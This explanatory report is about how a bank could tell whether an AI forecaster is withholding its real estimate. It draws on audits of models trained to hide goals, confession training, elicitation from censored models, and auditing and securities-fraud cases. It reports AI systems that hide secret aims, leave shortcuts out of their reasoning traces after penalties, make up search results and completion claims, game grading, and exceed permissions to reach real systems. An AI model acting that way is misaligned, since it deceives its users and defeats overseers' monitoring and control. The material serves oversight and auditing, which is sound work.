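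The two prompting techniques also need a control. If a bank makes its forecaster continue the words "My real estimate was", it will get a number whether or not there was a hidden estimate. The bank should use the same prompt for its comparison suppliers and check whether the number is unusually high only for the supplier that failed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more varied secrets in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, not to confess when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then listed up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

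With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. They used another model to write many varied prompts, then had the target write user messages or continue plain text. Tools that read internal states gave mixed results, although one raised success from 0% to 88% for one behaviour in one group of models.

In one of the behaviours, the model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but gave everyone else normal feedback, much like a forecaster that is too optimistic only with its own client. The investigator usually missed this in ordinary conversation. It saw the difference when it had the model write messages as various users and sent back the ones that mentioned working at Anthropic. A bank could similarly write to a model as a supplier, an outside analyst and a bank manager, each time requesting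 the same forecast from the same evidence.

The investigators often had good evidence but didn't use it. They tended to try a useful tool five or ten times and then return to conversation, and they followed false leads. They sometimes saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigators would report one in a model that had none. A successful audit could also include as many as nine wrong guesses out of ten.

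### Training a model to admit what it hid

Another approach is to train the model to answer questions about itself honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer. It then answered truthfully when asked whether its answer was correct.

The researchers next gave the model tasks with a second, secret aim, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep that aim confidential. They then asked it whether it had hidden goals. They scored the answers with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of secret aims the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret aim. The retrained model scored 0.98, falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases, and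 revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

For the training to work well, the model's admissions had to match what it believed. The researchers repeated the training with difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. The model mostly stopped revealing secret aims in later tasks when they trained it to call its sincere mistakes false, but much of its honesty returned when they trained it to call those mistakes true.

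A bank that trains its forecasting model to confess to false statements should use questions on which it knows what the model believed, such as simple facts, and keep the outcomes of forecasts out of the training. If the bank trained the model to confess to a false statement every time it missed a default, the model would learn to judge its forecasts by hindsight, since most of them were probably sincere.

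When the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, the retrained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before retraining. It may therefore have been more open partly because it was more likely to break the instruction to keep quiet. The secrets were in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a model would admit to a habit it had picked up in training, which it may not be able to describe.

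A bank doesn't have to put such a model into service, because it can question a retrained copy about the original model's work. The researchers tested this by having the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks and then questioning a retrained copy about the transcripts. They found slightly fewer secret aims and noticeably fewer details than when the retrained model did the tasks itself, but still far more than when they questioned the original. They trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's customer interface, so the method doesn't always require access to the weights.

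### Retraining a forecaster

None of these studies tested a forecaster, but a bank could adapt Deeb and Roger's design by retraining a copy of its system on other questions and then rerunning the saved prompt for the failed supplier. To keep news of the default out of the training, every training question should have an outcome that was public before the system made its 4% forecast, and none should involve the supplier, its main customer or its lender. If another model writes the example answers, as Claude did in the blind audit, that model should also date from before the default so that its reasoning can't contain later news.

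The training questions should include defaults at the usual rate. If one supplier in 25 normally defaults but half of the training examples end in default, the model may learn to raise every forecast. The change in the base rate alone multiplies the odds by 24, which would turn a 4% forecast into 50%.

The bank then gives the same training to a model that it knows to be honest, ideally an earlier version of the same system. These invented figures show how the comparison works:

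| Forecast | Before retraining | After retraining | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model, failed supplier | 4% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Suspected model, suppliers without warnings | 3% | 4% | 1.3 |
| Honest model, failed supplier | 5% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Honest model, suppliers without warnings | 3% | 4% | 1.3 |

If the suspected model had responded like the honest one, its forecast for the failed supplier would have risen from 4% to about 7%. Withholding could explain the rest of the rise, but the suspected model may instead have been worse at connecting facts and so learned more from the examples. The honest model should therefore be about equally bad at combining warnings, which the bank can check beforehand with other suppliers.

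Retraining on unrelated questions, such as whether shipments will arrive on time, can help tell ignorance from withholding. Such questions teach a model little about how pledged invoices and a lost customer together affect the risk of default. If its default forecast still rises much more than the honest model's, the training has more likely removed a general habit of understating risk. If the forecast doesn't rise, the bank learns little, because a model may hold back only on defaults, just as Oak held back on only one task.

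As with the stakes test, the bank should repeat the comparison on dozens of suppliers with similar warnings, including some that survived. Because suppliers in one industry tend to fail together, it should leave whole industries out of the training and test on those. It should also train another copy to understate defaults and check that the method exposes it. If the method misses this, finding nothing in the suspected model is very weak evidence that the model isn't withholding.

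The training prompts should look exactly like those the system receives in daily use, so that the model cannot use their format or old dates to tell training from real use.

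## What has been seen in deployed systems

Withholding also arises in systems that people use, at least on political subjects. The audits couldn't show this, because researchers had planted the hidden behaviours in the audited models. Chinese developers have released open models that refuse, deflect or answer falsely when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of the Uyghurs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an overseer can get the truth out of such models.

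### Models trained to censor

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and asked the open model Qwen3-32B each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To list the correct facts for each question, they sampled 20 answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This produced more than 1,500 facts.

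Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 37% of its answers and refused to answer 6% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the figures were 45% and 18%. The researchers chose questions that produced falsehoods, so these rates don't show how often the models mislead people about politics in general.

The models clearly know much of what they leave out, because they sometimes give the right answer. A single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts on average, but over ten answers the model stated 69% of them correctly more often than it contradicted them. Further evidence came from training the smaller model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics and so could not have taught it the facts. After this training, the share of facts it gave over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%.

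The table compares some of the techniques they tried. "False answers" are single answers that contradicted at least one fact. "Facts recovered" are facts that, across ten answers, the model stated correctly more often than it contradicted.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: false answers | Qwen3-32B: facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69% | 45% | 26% |
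| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 35% | 76% | 36% | 27% |
| Continuing a document instead of a chat | 17% | 85% | 29% | 61% |
| Showing 16 truthful answers first | 21% | 86% | 48% | 50% |
| Training on unrelated honesty examples | 33% | 77% | 37% | 73% |
| Writing the user's next message | 41% | 54% | 15% | 18% |
| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 4% | 98% | 4% | 98% |

In the document technique, the researchers gave the model an unfinished text instead of a chat. The text described a censored Chinese AI's evasive answer to a question and stopped where an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer the same question. Censorship training probably acts mainly on a model's replies in conversation, which would explain why its effect is weaker in a different format. The 16 truthful answers were the model's own replies to general questions. Random chat exchanges also helped, so the researchers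 suspect that the truthful answers work mostly by disrupting the model's tendency to censor.

In Cywiński and colleagues' earlier study, having a model write the user's next message worked over 90% of the time on two of the planted secrets. Here it recovered fewer facts than using no technique. Success on a planted secret is therefore a poor guide to how well a technique will work on a habit that a developer trained into a model.

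The document technique worked even better on some larger models. It cut false answers from 38% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 4%, and from 44% to 14% for Qwen3.5-397B. No technique eliminated false answers in any of the censored models. Some of the remaining false answers may come from ignorance, since a model can withhold some facts about a subject and not know others.

The easiest technique for a bank to borrow is to show examples first, placing 16 settled questions that the forecaster answered well, none about defaults, before the supplier prompt. These examples don't hint that the forecast should be higher, as a document contrasting a biased forecaster with an unbiased one would. The bank would still need to test them on its comparison suppliers.

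### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers. The best method was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better, at 90% and 6%. The smaller model flagged 96% of untruthful answers and 29% of truthful ones.

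Asking the models directly whether they had just said anything inaccurate worked less well. The smaller model answered yes after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. A probe on its activations flagged 69% of the untruthful answers with a 3% false alarm rate, but on Qwen3-32B the probe wrongly flagged 43% of truthful answers. All these results exclude partly right answers, which would be harder to classify.

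A bank could show its forecaster the 4% forecast, say that another system made it, and ask whether the number is too low. If the forecaster suggests 15%, it can evidently reach a higher estimate from the same evidence, but the question may have prompted it to connect the two warnings.

### Why censorship is not strategic withholding

The developers trained the models to avoid these topics, and a model can follow such a habit without expecting its answer to have consequences. Casademunt and colleagues didn't threaten or reward the models, and 16 unrelated answers were enough to weaken the habit. They never varied the stakes, so they can't fully rule out that the models were acting partly strategically, but training alone explains what they observed.

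A vendor could train a forecaster to play down bad news about certain companies, much as these developers trained their models to play down certain events. Its probabilities for bad news would then be too low regardless of the consequences described in the prompt, so a test that changes the stakes would miss the bias. Comparing the forecasts with those of another developer's model would be more likely to reveal it.

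### How often models guess

Models also give many confident wrong answers because they don't know the right one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates in late October of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

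These figures come from a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just removed questions that were public or too easy and corrected faulty ones, so the figures can't be compared with older rates.

Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of the five, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) also notes that Carbon's rate is higher than Argon's, although Carbon improved on Argon in other respects.

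A confident wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of concealment in some models and much stronger evidence in others. Suppose a model fails to give the right answer, other evidence puts the chance that it is withholding at 20%, and a withholding model always gives a false answer. If the model guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, a false answer raises that chance only to 30%. If it guesses as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, a false answer raises it to 86%.

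The second figure doesn't apply to most forecasts, because a model can't decline when the prompt requires a probability. Refusals are also ambiguous. Argon declines 96% of the questions it can't answer correctly, so if it declined in order to withhold something, an overseer could easily assume it didn't know the answer.

Models can also leave out important facts for ordinary reasons. On one software test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was more likely to omit key facts. Nothing suggests that it was hiding them. If a bank switched its research agents from the older model to the newer one, fewer warnings might reach its forecaster because the agents write differently.

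### What a reasoning trace can prove

An admission in a reasoning trace can be strong evidence that a model withheld something it knew. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent from an official tutorial by Google and the data-science site Kaggle. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent noted in its trace that a rule in its instructions applied and that it could comply by declining. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. In the trace, it also wrote about the concealment and what evaluators could observe. No one had attacked or tricked the agent. Its final answer alone would not have revealed that it knew about the rule.

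A trace without an admission proves much less, especially if the developer has penalised what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident in one training run. A penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model.

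During that run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An overseer who only counted the words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

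In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this compares only two runs. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The change greatly reduces what an overseer can learn from a clean trace. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a shortcut at 20%, and honest work always produces a clean trace. If the model fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, a clean trace lowers the chance to about 3%. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 8%. These rates may not apply to forecasts. When forecasting, models have written clean traces while using knowledge they were supposed to ignore, and have often failed to mention articles that changed their probabilities.

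Anthropic, like Google, has put such pressure on traces. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a safety report that Anthropic published in August, lists among the company's disclosures that training exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A bank should therefore ask its vendor whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of the traces.

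Some models can also control their written reasoning on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

Even a complete trace may not show whether a false statement was deliberate. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, reports that when models misrepresent their work, their traces often show no plan to deceive. In a typical trace, the model writes only that it will summarise what it has done, then gives a false summary. This could come from hidden intent or from a habit of writing reports that sound successful. Across many models, those that cheat more on tasks also invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The correlation suggests a general carelessness about truth,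 but differences in developers' priorities could also explain it.

### What developers have reported

Casademunt and colleagues cite two earlier cases. Anthropic documented in November 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't check. The research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and reported that it claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. An overseer can disprove such false accounts with a log of the model's actions, but a log can't contain a forecast that the model never stated.

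Other incidents from 2026 involve models that exceeded their permissions, which is a different fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

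Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

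Software can look for traces of internet access, such as web addresses. A developer couldn't search for withheld forecasts in the same way, because an understated probability leaves no recognisable trace.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots incidents by overreach and deceptiveness in its *June 2026 progress report*. The distinction is useful here because an agent can break into a system and report it openly, or mislead the user while staying within its permissions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes failures of both kinds in leading models, including sabotaged code and false labels. These case studies show what models can do, but not how often such failures happen in use.

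Developers now also check for deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in the assessment of chemical and biological risks. According to Dragan and Popa, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### How much one developer's evidence can rule out

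Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, Anthropic's training methods and direct assessments of the models.

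Anthropic makes a weaker claim about severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, arguing that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. A forecaster that understated only default risks would be misaligned in this narrow way, though probably not severely by the report's standards. The report also argues that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging (underperformance spread thinly over many tasks) is likely to be prevented. A bank can take little reassurance from either argument, because it can lose money long before harm becomes catastrophic. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

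METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the use of agents inside four developers. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The researchers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

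The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank that reads only a vendor's published safety report may therefore form too favourable a view.

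If limited ability is the main reason to expect little harm, that reason weakens as models improve. A model also needs far less ability to report 4% when its estimate is 15% than to cause a catastrophe, so it could be too weak to pose the dangers METR considered in its review and still be able to withhold a forecast.

### No documented case of a concealed forecast

None of these studies, incident reports and reviews documents a deployed system that concealed a forecast for its own ends. But none was designed to look for one, so they provide little evidence of how common such concealment is.

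A dedicated search would have to be fairly large. If an overseer examined 150 missed forecasts with a perfect test and found no withholding, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. With a test that catches 80% of cases, the rate could be as high as 2.5%. No available test for withheld forecasts has a known detection rate, so an overseer can't yet calculate this upper limit for a real system.

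## How auditors and courts treat failed financial forecasts

Company managers may also have reasons to distort their forecasts. For example, a lender's managers estimate how much of the money it has lent will not be repaid, and a low estimate raises that year's profit. If losses exceed the estimate, auditors and sometimes courts have to look beyond the outcome to decide whether the managers were unlucky, careless or dishonest.

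### The retrospective review

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules that many countries adopt. One of them, ISA 540, covers estimates in company accounts, and AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reprints it for auditors in the Philippines. Auditors must carry out a retrospective review, in which they compare earlier estimates with what happened and use the result to judge where this year's accounts are most likely to be wrong. According to the IAASB (2026), later amendments to match another standard changed some terms but not what auditors have to do.

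Under ISA 540, a gap between an estimate and the outcome "does not necessarily represent a misstatement". The gap may be a misstatement if the managers had the relevant information when they finalised the accounts, or could reasonably have been expected to obtain it and take it into account. An auditor applying this test to an AI forecaster would fault a forecast that missed a public registry filing because the system searched badly, just as if the system had read the filing and ignored it. The test can therefore distinguish a faulty process from bad luck, but it can't show which of these two faults occurred.

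The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2501*, later events are relevant evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. If the failed supplier defaulted because a fire destroyed its factory in the second month, the default is not evidence for or against the 4% forecast. If it defaulted because the lender that held its invoices stopped lending, the weakness probably existed when the system made the forecast. Conditions are more likely to have changed as more time passes after the estimate.

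Auditors also look for errors that lean one way. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, they should compare the previous year's estimates with the results "with the benefit of hindsight" to check for possible bias by managers. They should not use this comparison to reopen judgements that the auditor made on the information available then.

A pattern of estimates can matter even if each estimate is acceptable. Suppose a lender makes eight estimates, and the auditor considers anything from $10 million to $14 million reasonable for each. If the managers choose $10 million every time, each estimate is reasonable, but their total is $16 million lower than if the managers had chosen the middle of the range. Auditors therefore have to evaluate the estimates for bias as a group as well as one by one.

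The IAASB (2025) recently revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, in response to public concern about auditors' role in detecting fraud. The new version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) gives the full text. Auditors who find signs of bias must reconsider the estimates as a whole, take the retrospective review into account and evaluate whether the bias may point to fraud.

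Fraud differs from error only in being intentional, and the PCAOB acknowledges that intent is hard to determine. Auditors rarely have direct evidence of it. A missing contract may suggest concealment, but someone may have misfiled it. Auditors therefore look for the circumstances in which people commit fraud, such as pressure to meet a profit target, weak controls and a way for managers to justify the act to themselves. Auditors don't decide whether anyone has broken the law.

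Auditors can also make their own estimate and compare it with the managers'. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. For the same reason, a bank that asks comparable models to forecast the failed supplier's default should keep the original 4% forecast out of their prompts.

### Errors that the forecaster could have predicted

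Economists ask a statistical version of the auditor's question. A forecaster who uses all the available information well will still make errors, but nobody could have predicted those errors from that information. If forecasts are consistently too low when a certain warning is present, the forecaster should have raised those forecasts.

The standard test goes back to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

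outcome = a + b × forecast + error

For a good forecaster, a should be close to 0 and b close to 1. If a is 2 and b is 1, outcomes are on average two units higher than the forecasts, and adding two to every forecast would have made them more accurate. A broader version of the test checks whether anything else the forecaster knew at the time predicts the errors.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. One test compares successive revisions of a forecast and doesn't require knowing the outcome. Each revision of an efficient forecast should reflect only new information, so earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. The forecasters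 were apparently slow to adjust to news, but revisions alone can't show whether they were slow to understand it or preferred to report it in small steps.

A bank can run the broader test on its AI forecaster. In this invented example, the prompt contained every relevant filing, and the system's default forecasts averaged 4% both for suppliers that had pledged their invoices and for those that hadn't.

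| Suppliers | Number | Defaults implied by the forecasts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had pledged their invoices | 100 | 4 | 12 |
| Had not | 400 | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 27 |

A total of 27 could easily occur by chance, so an overall calibration check would find nothing unusual. But if defaults were independent, 12 or more among the first 100 suppliers would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The system had information that would have improved its forecasts, but the forecasts didn't reflect it. The bank should check that the 12 companies don't all belong to one industry. It should also choose which warnings to test before looking at the outcomes, since a few of the dozens of possible warnings will seem important by chance.

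### Inferring what a forecaster wants to avoid

These tests assume that a forecaster minds forecasting too high as much as forecasting too low, but few people do. A manager whose bonus depends on profit, for example, may prefer to forecast loan losses too low. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) instead assumes that the forecaster uses information well, and infers from the errors which mistakes the forecaster is trying to avoid. The method needs only the forecasts, the outcomes and some of the information the forecaster had, so someone with black-box access can use it.

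Suppose a lender's managers made 20 forecasts of loan losses, and 16 were too low. If they had raised all their forecasts by a small amount, they would have reduced the error in 16 cases and increased it in four. If they were content with their forecasts as they stood, the gain and the harm must have balanced:

0.8 × cost of being too low = 0.2 × cost of being too high

The pattern therefore fits someone for whom forecasting too high is four times as harmful as forecasting too low. More generally, the economists weight errors by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, α is the share of forecasts that are too high, which is 0.2 here.

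Twenty forecasts allow only a rough estimate of the cost ratio. An unbiased forecaster would have 16 or more errors on the same side only about 1% of the time, so the bias is probably real. But the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.3 and 16, even if the errors were independent. They may not be, because one recession can make a whole run of loss forecasts too low.

The answer also depends on how costs grow with the size of the error. Suppose the 16 low forecasts each missed by $1 million and the four high ones each missed by $4 million, so the errors total $16 million in each direction and average zero. If costs rise with the square of the error, this pattern fits a manager who considers high and low errors of the same size equally bad. An auditor who only counts the errors in each direction could still suspect that manager.

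The economists then test whether one cost ratio explains all the errors. Suppose ten of the 20 forecasts followed a sharp rise in late payments. If the managers used this information well and simply disliked forecasting too high, about eight forecasts in each group of ten should be too low. If all ten forecasts after the rise were too low but only six of the other ten were, no single ratio fits both groups, which suggests that the managers gave late payments too little weight. A difference that large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the test needs many more than 20 forecasts.

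The same three economists applied the method to professional forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). They studied 108 people who had each forecast US economic growth for at least 20 quarters, and 90 of them had predicted too little growth on average. Under the usual assumption that overpredicting growth is as bad as underpredicting it, 29 failed the standard test, although only about five should have failed by chance. When the economists allowed one error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to roughly what chance would produce. Modest differences were enough, with most estimates of α between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, overpredicting growth is one and a half times as bad as underpredicting it.

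A smaller survey that recorded where forecasters worked hints that real incentives were behind this. The assumption of equal costs and good use of information failed at the 10% level for six of 15 bank economists, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics. The economists who ran the test consider this sample too small to settle the matter, and warn that the test often misses poor use of information with so few forecasts per person.

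### Why the errors do not reveal a motive

Elliott and colleagues prove that a stronger dislike of one kind of error and poor use of information can produce identical results in the standard tests. The two can also cancel out, so a forecaster with both can pass. Allowing for the dislike helps, but it doesn't tell an overseer why the forecasts err in one direction. Managers who forecast low losses to protect a bonus and managers who sincerely rely on outdated loss rates could both produce the 16 low forecasts.

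Whether a forecaster suppresses specific warnings or doesn't understand them, those warnings will predict its errors. In the table of 500 suppliers, the 12 defaults among companies with pledged invoices fit either explanation. A bank can use an efficiency test to find out which information is missing from the forecasts. It needs other evidence, such as what happens to the forecast when the stakes change, to find out whether the system was concealing that information.

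Counting high and low errors doesn't work for yes-or-no events. An honest 4% forecast is "too high" 96% of the time, because most suppliers survive and the outcome is then 0. But the squared-error version of the method does work and gives a simple rule. A forecaster who minimises squared error, with weights α and 1 − α, multiplies the odds of its real estimate by α/(1 − α):

stated odds = real odds × α/(1 − α)

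If the penalty for overstating a risk is four times the penalty for understating it, α is 0.2 and the forecast odds are a quarter of the estimated odds. An estimate of 15% then becomes a forecast of about 4%. A fairly ordinary dislike of false alarms could therefore explain the whole gap in the supplier case.

A bank can easily detect that a system understates default risk if it does so in every forecast. Among 500 suppliers to which the system privately gives a 15% chance of default but reports 4%, about 75 would default instead of 20. The bank can then correct the forecasts by multiplying the odds by four, whatever the reason for the distortion. If the system understates the risk in only a handful of forecasts, the bank won't have enough outcomes to notice.

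### Analysts who contradicted their own ratings

Investigators can sometimes read a forecaster's private view instead of having to infer it. In the late 1990s, American investment banks published ratings of companies' shares while earning fees from some of those companies. Ten of the banks settled with US regulators and state authorities in April 2003 for about $1.4 billion. Two well-known analysts, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, also settled and accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

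Emails were central to the case. According to the affidavit that the New York Attorney General's office filed in 2002, Blodget called the internet company InfoSpace a "powder keg" in July 2000 and a "piece of junk" that October, while Merrill publicly gave the company its highest rating. The office also alleged that for more than two years, Merrill's internet analysts never published either of the two lowest ratings on their five-point scale, "reduce" and "sell".

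The emails were strong evidence because they showed the same person judging the same company at about the same time, with only the audience changed. If an analyst had already put a warning in writing, ignorance couldn't explain its absence from the public rating. But an email insulting a company wasn't necessarily a forecast, since an investor can think a company is poor and still expect its share price to rise. Merrill at first objected that the investigators had taken the emails out of context. The best evidence about a rating came from emails that discussed the rating itself or the banking fees that depended on it.

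Private statements can be false too. Grubman raised his rating of the telephone company AT&T in 1999. He wrote in a 2001 email that he had done so to help the head of Citigroup, which owned Salomon, in a boardroom struggle and to get his children into a nursery school. He later said that he had invented this story to seem important. An overseer who finds a private remark that contradicts a public forecast still has to consider whether the writer had a motive to lie in private, such as impressing the recipient.

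The banks and the two analysts neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court decided what the analysts had believed. In *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against investors who had sued Merrill, mainly because they had not adequately alleged that the false ratings caused their losses.

### The case against Standard and Poor's

In February 2013, the US Justice Department sued the credit-rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) over ratings issued between 2004 and 2007. A credit rating is in effect a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. S&P had given its highest rating to many securities built from home loans, and large numbers of those securities later failed. The companies that created the securities paid S&P to rate them. The government alleged that S&P had told investors its ratings were independent while it adjusted them in those companies'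 favor to keep their business.

The government relied on three kinds of evidence. The first was data from a group of S&P employees who tracked how existing mortgage securities were performing. By early 2007 the figures were so bad that, according to the complaint, analysts at first suspected typing errors. The second was internal messages in which employees worried about the housing market or joked about its collapse. Finally, the complaint described how concern about losing customers had delayed or weakened updates to the models behind the ratings.

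S&P replied that other forecasters had made the same mistake. It said that it had used the same data as the rest of the market, including government officials who said in 2007 that the problems seemed contained, and that another agency had given the same rating to every complex security the government cited. This suggests that competent forecasters with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion, but the argument is weaker than it looks because the rival agencies also took fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and so may have had the same bias. A bank that compares its forecaster with ten other models faces the same problem if their developers trained them in similar ways.

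The case ended in February 2015 without a trial. S&P paid $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, and signed a statement of facts acknowledging that the effect on its business had influenced decisions about testing and introducing updates to one of its models. It also acknowledged that relevant employees knew in 2007 that many of the loans were delinquent and losses were probable, but that S&P kept issuing and confirming high ratings without adjusting for the downgrades it expected. S&P withdrew its claim that the government had sued in revenge for its 2011 downgrade of US debt.

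The settlement contained no finding that S&P had broken the law, so whether anyone there had meant to defraud investors remained in dispute. The admissions do establish that people inside the company had the information and that commercial interests affected the models. The model updates matter most to someone overseeing an AI. If a company delays a better model because of what it would predict, every later forecast can follow the existing method faithfully and still be too optimistic, and only the model's history would reveal the problem.

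### What courts accept as proof of knowledge

To win a claim under the main US rule against securities fraud, investors must prove that the defendant intended to deceive them, although federal appeals courts also accept some forms of recklessness. Judges have long rejected claims based only on a bad outcome, calling them "fraud by hindsight".

Intent nearly always has to be inferred. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges must also weigh innocent explanations, and that an investor's suit can proceed only if the inference of intent is "at least as compelling as any opposing inference". Under this test, a log full of warnings wouldn't be enough if a failure to connect them better explained the forecast. The standard applies at the start of a lawsuit, and investors still have to prove their case afterwards.

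When a company is the defendant, a court also has to decide whose knowledge and intent count as the company's. One department may issue a forecast without having received a warning that another department holds. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to combine what different employees knew, and looked for intent in the individuals who made or approved the statement. Other courts are somewhat more flexible. The same question arises for an AI system if a research agent found the registry filing but never passed it to the forecasting model.

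People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can deny knowing it. The Supreme Court defined this behaviour, known as wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A company in Hong Kong had bought a fryer made by SEB and copied everything but its outward appearance. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without saying that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion.

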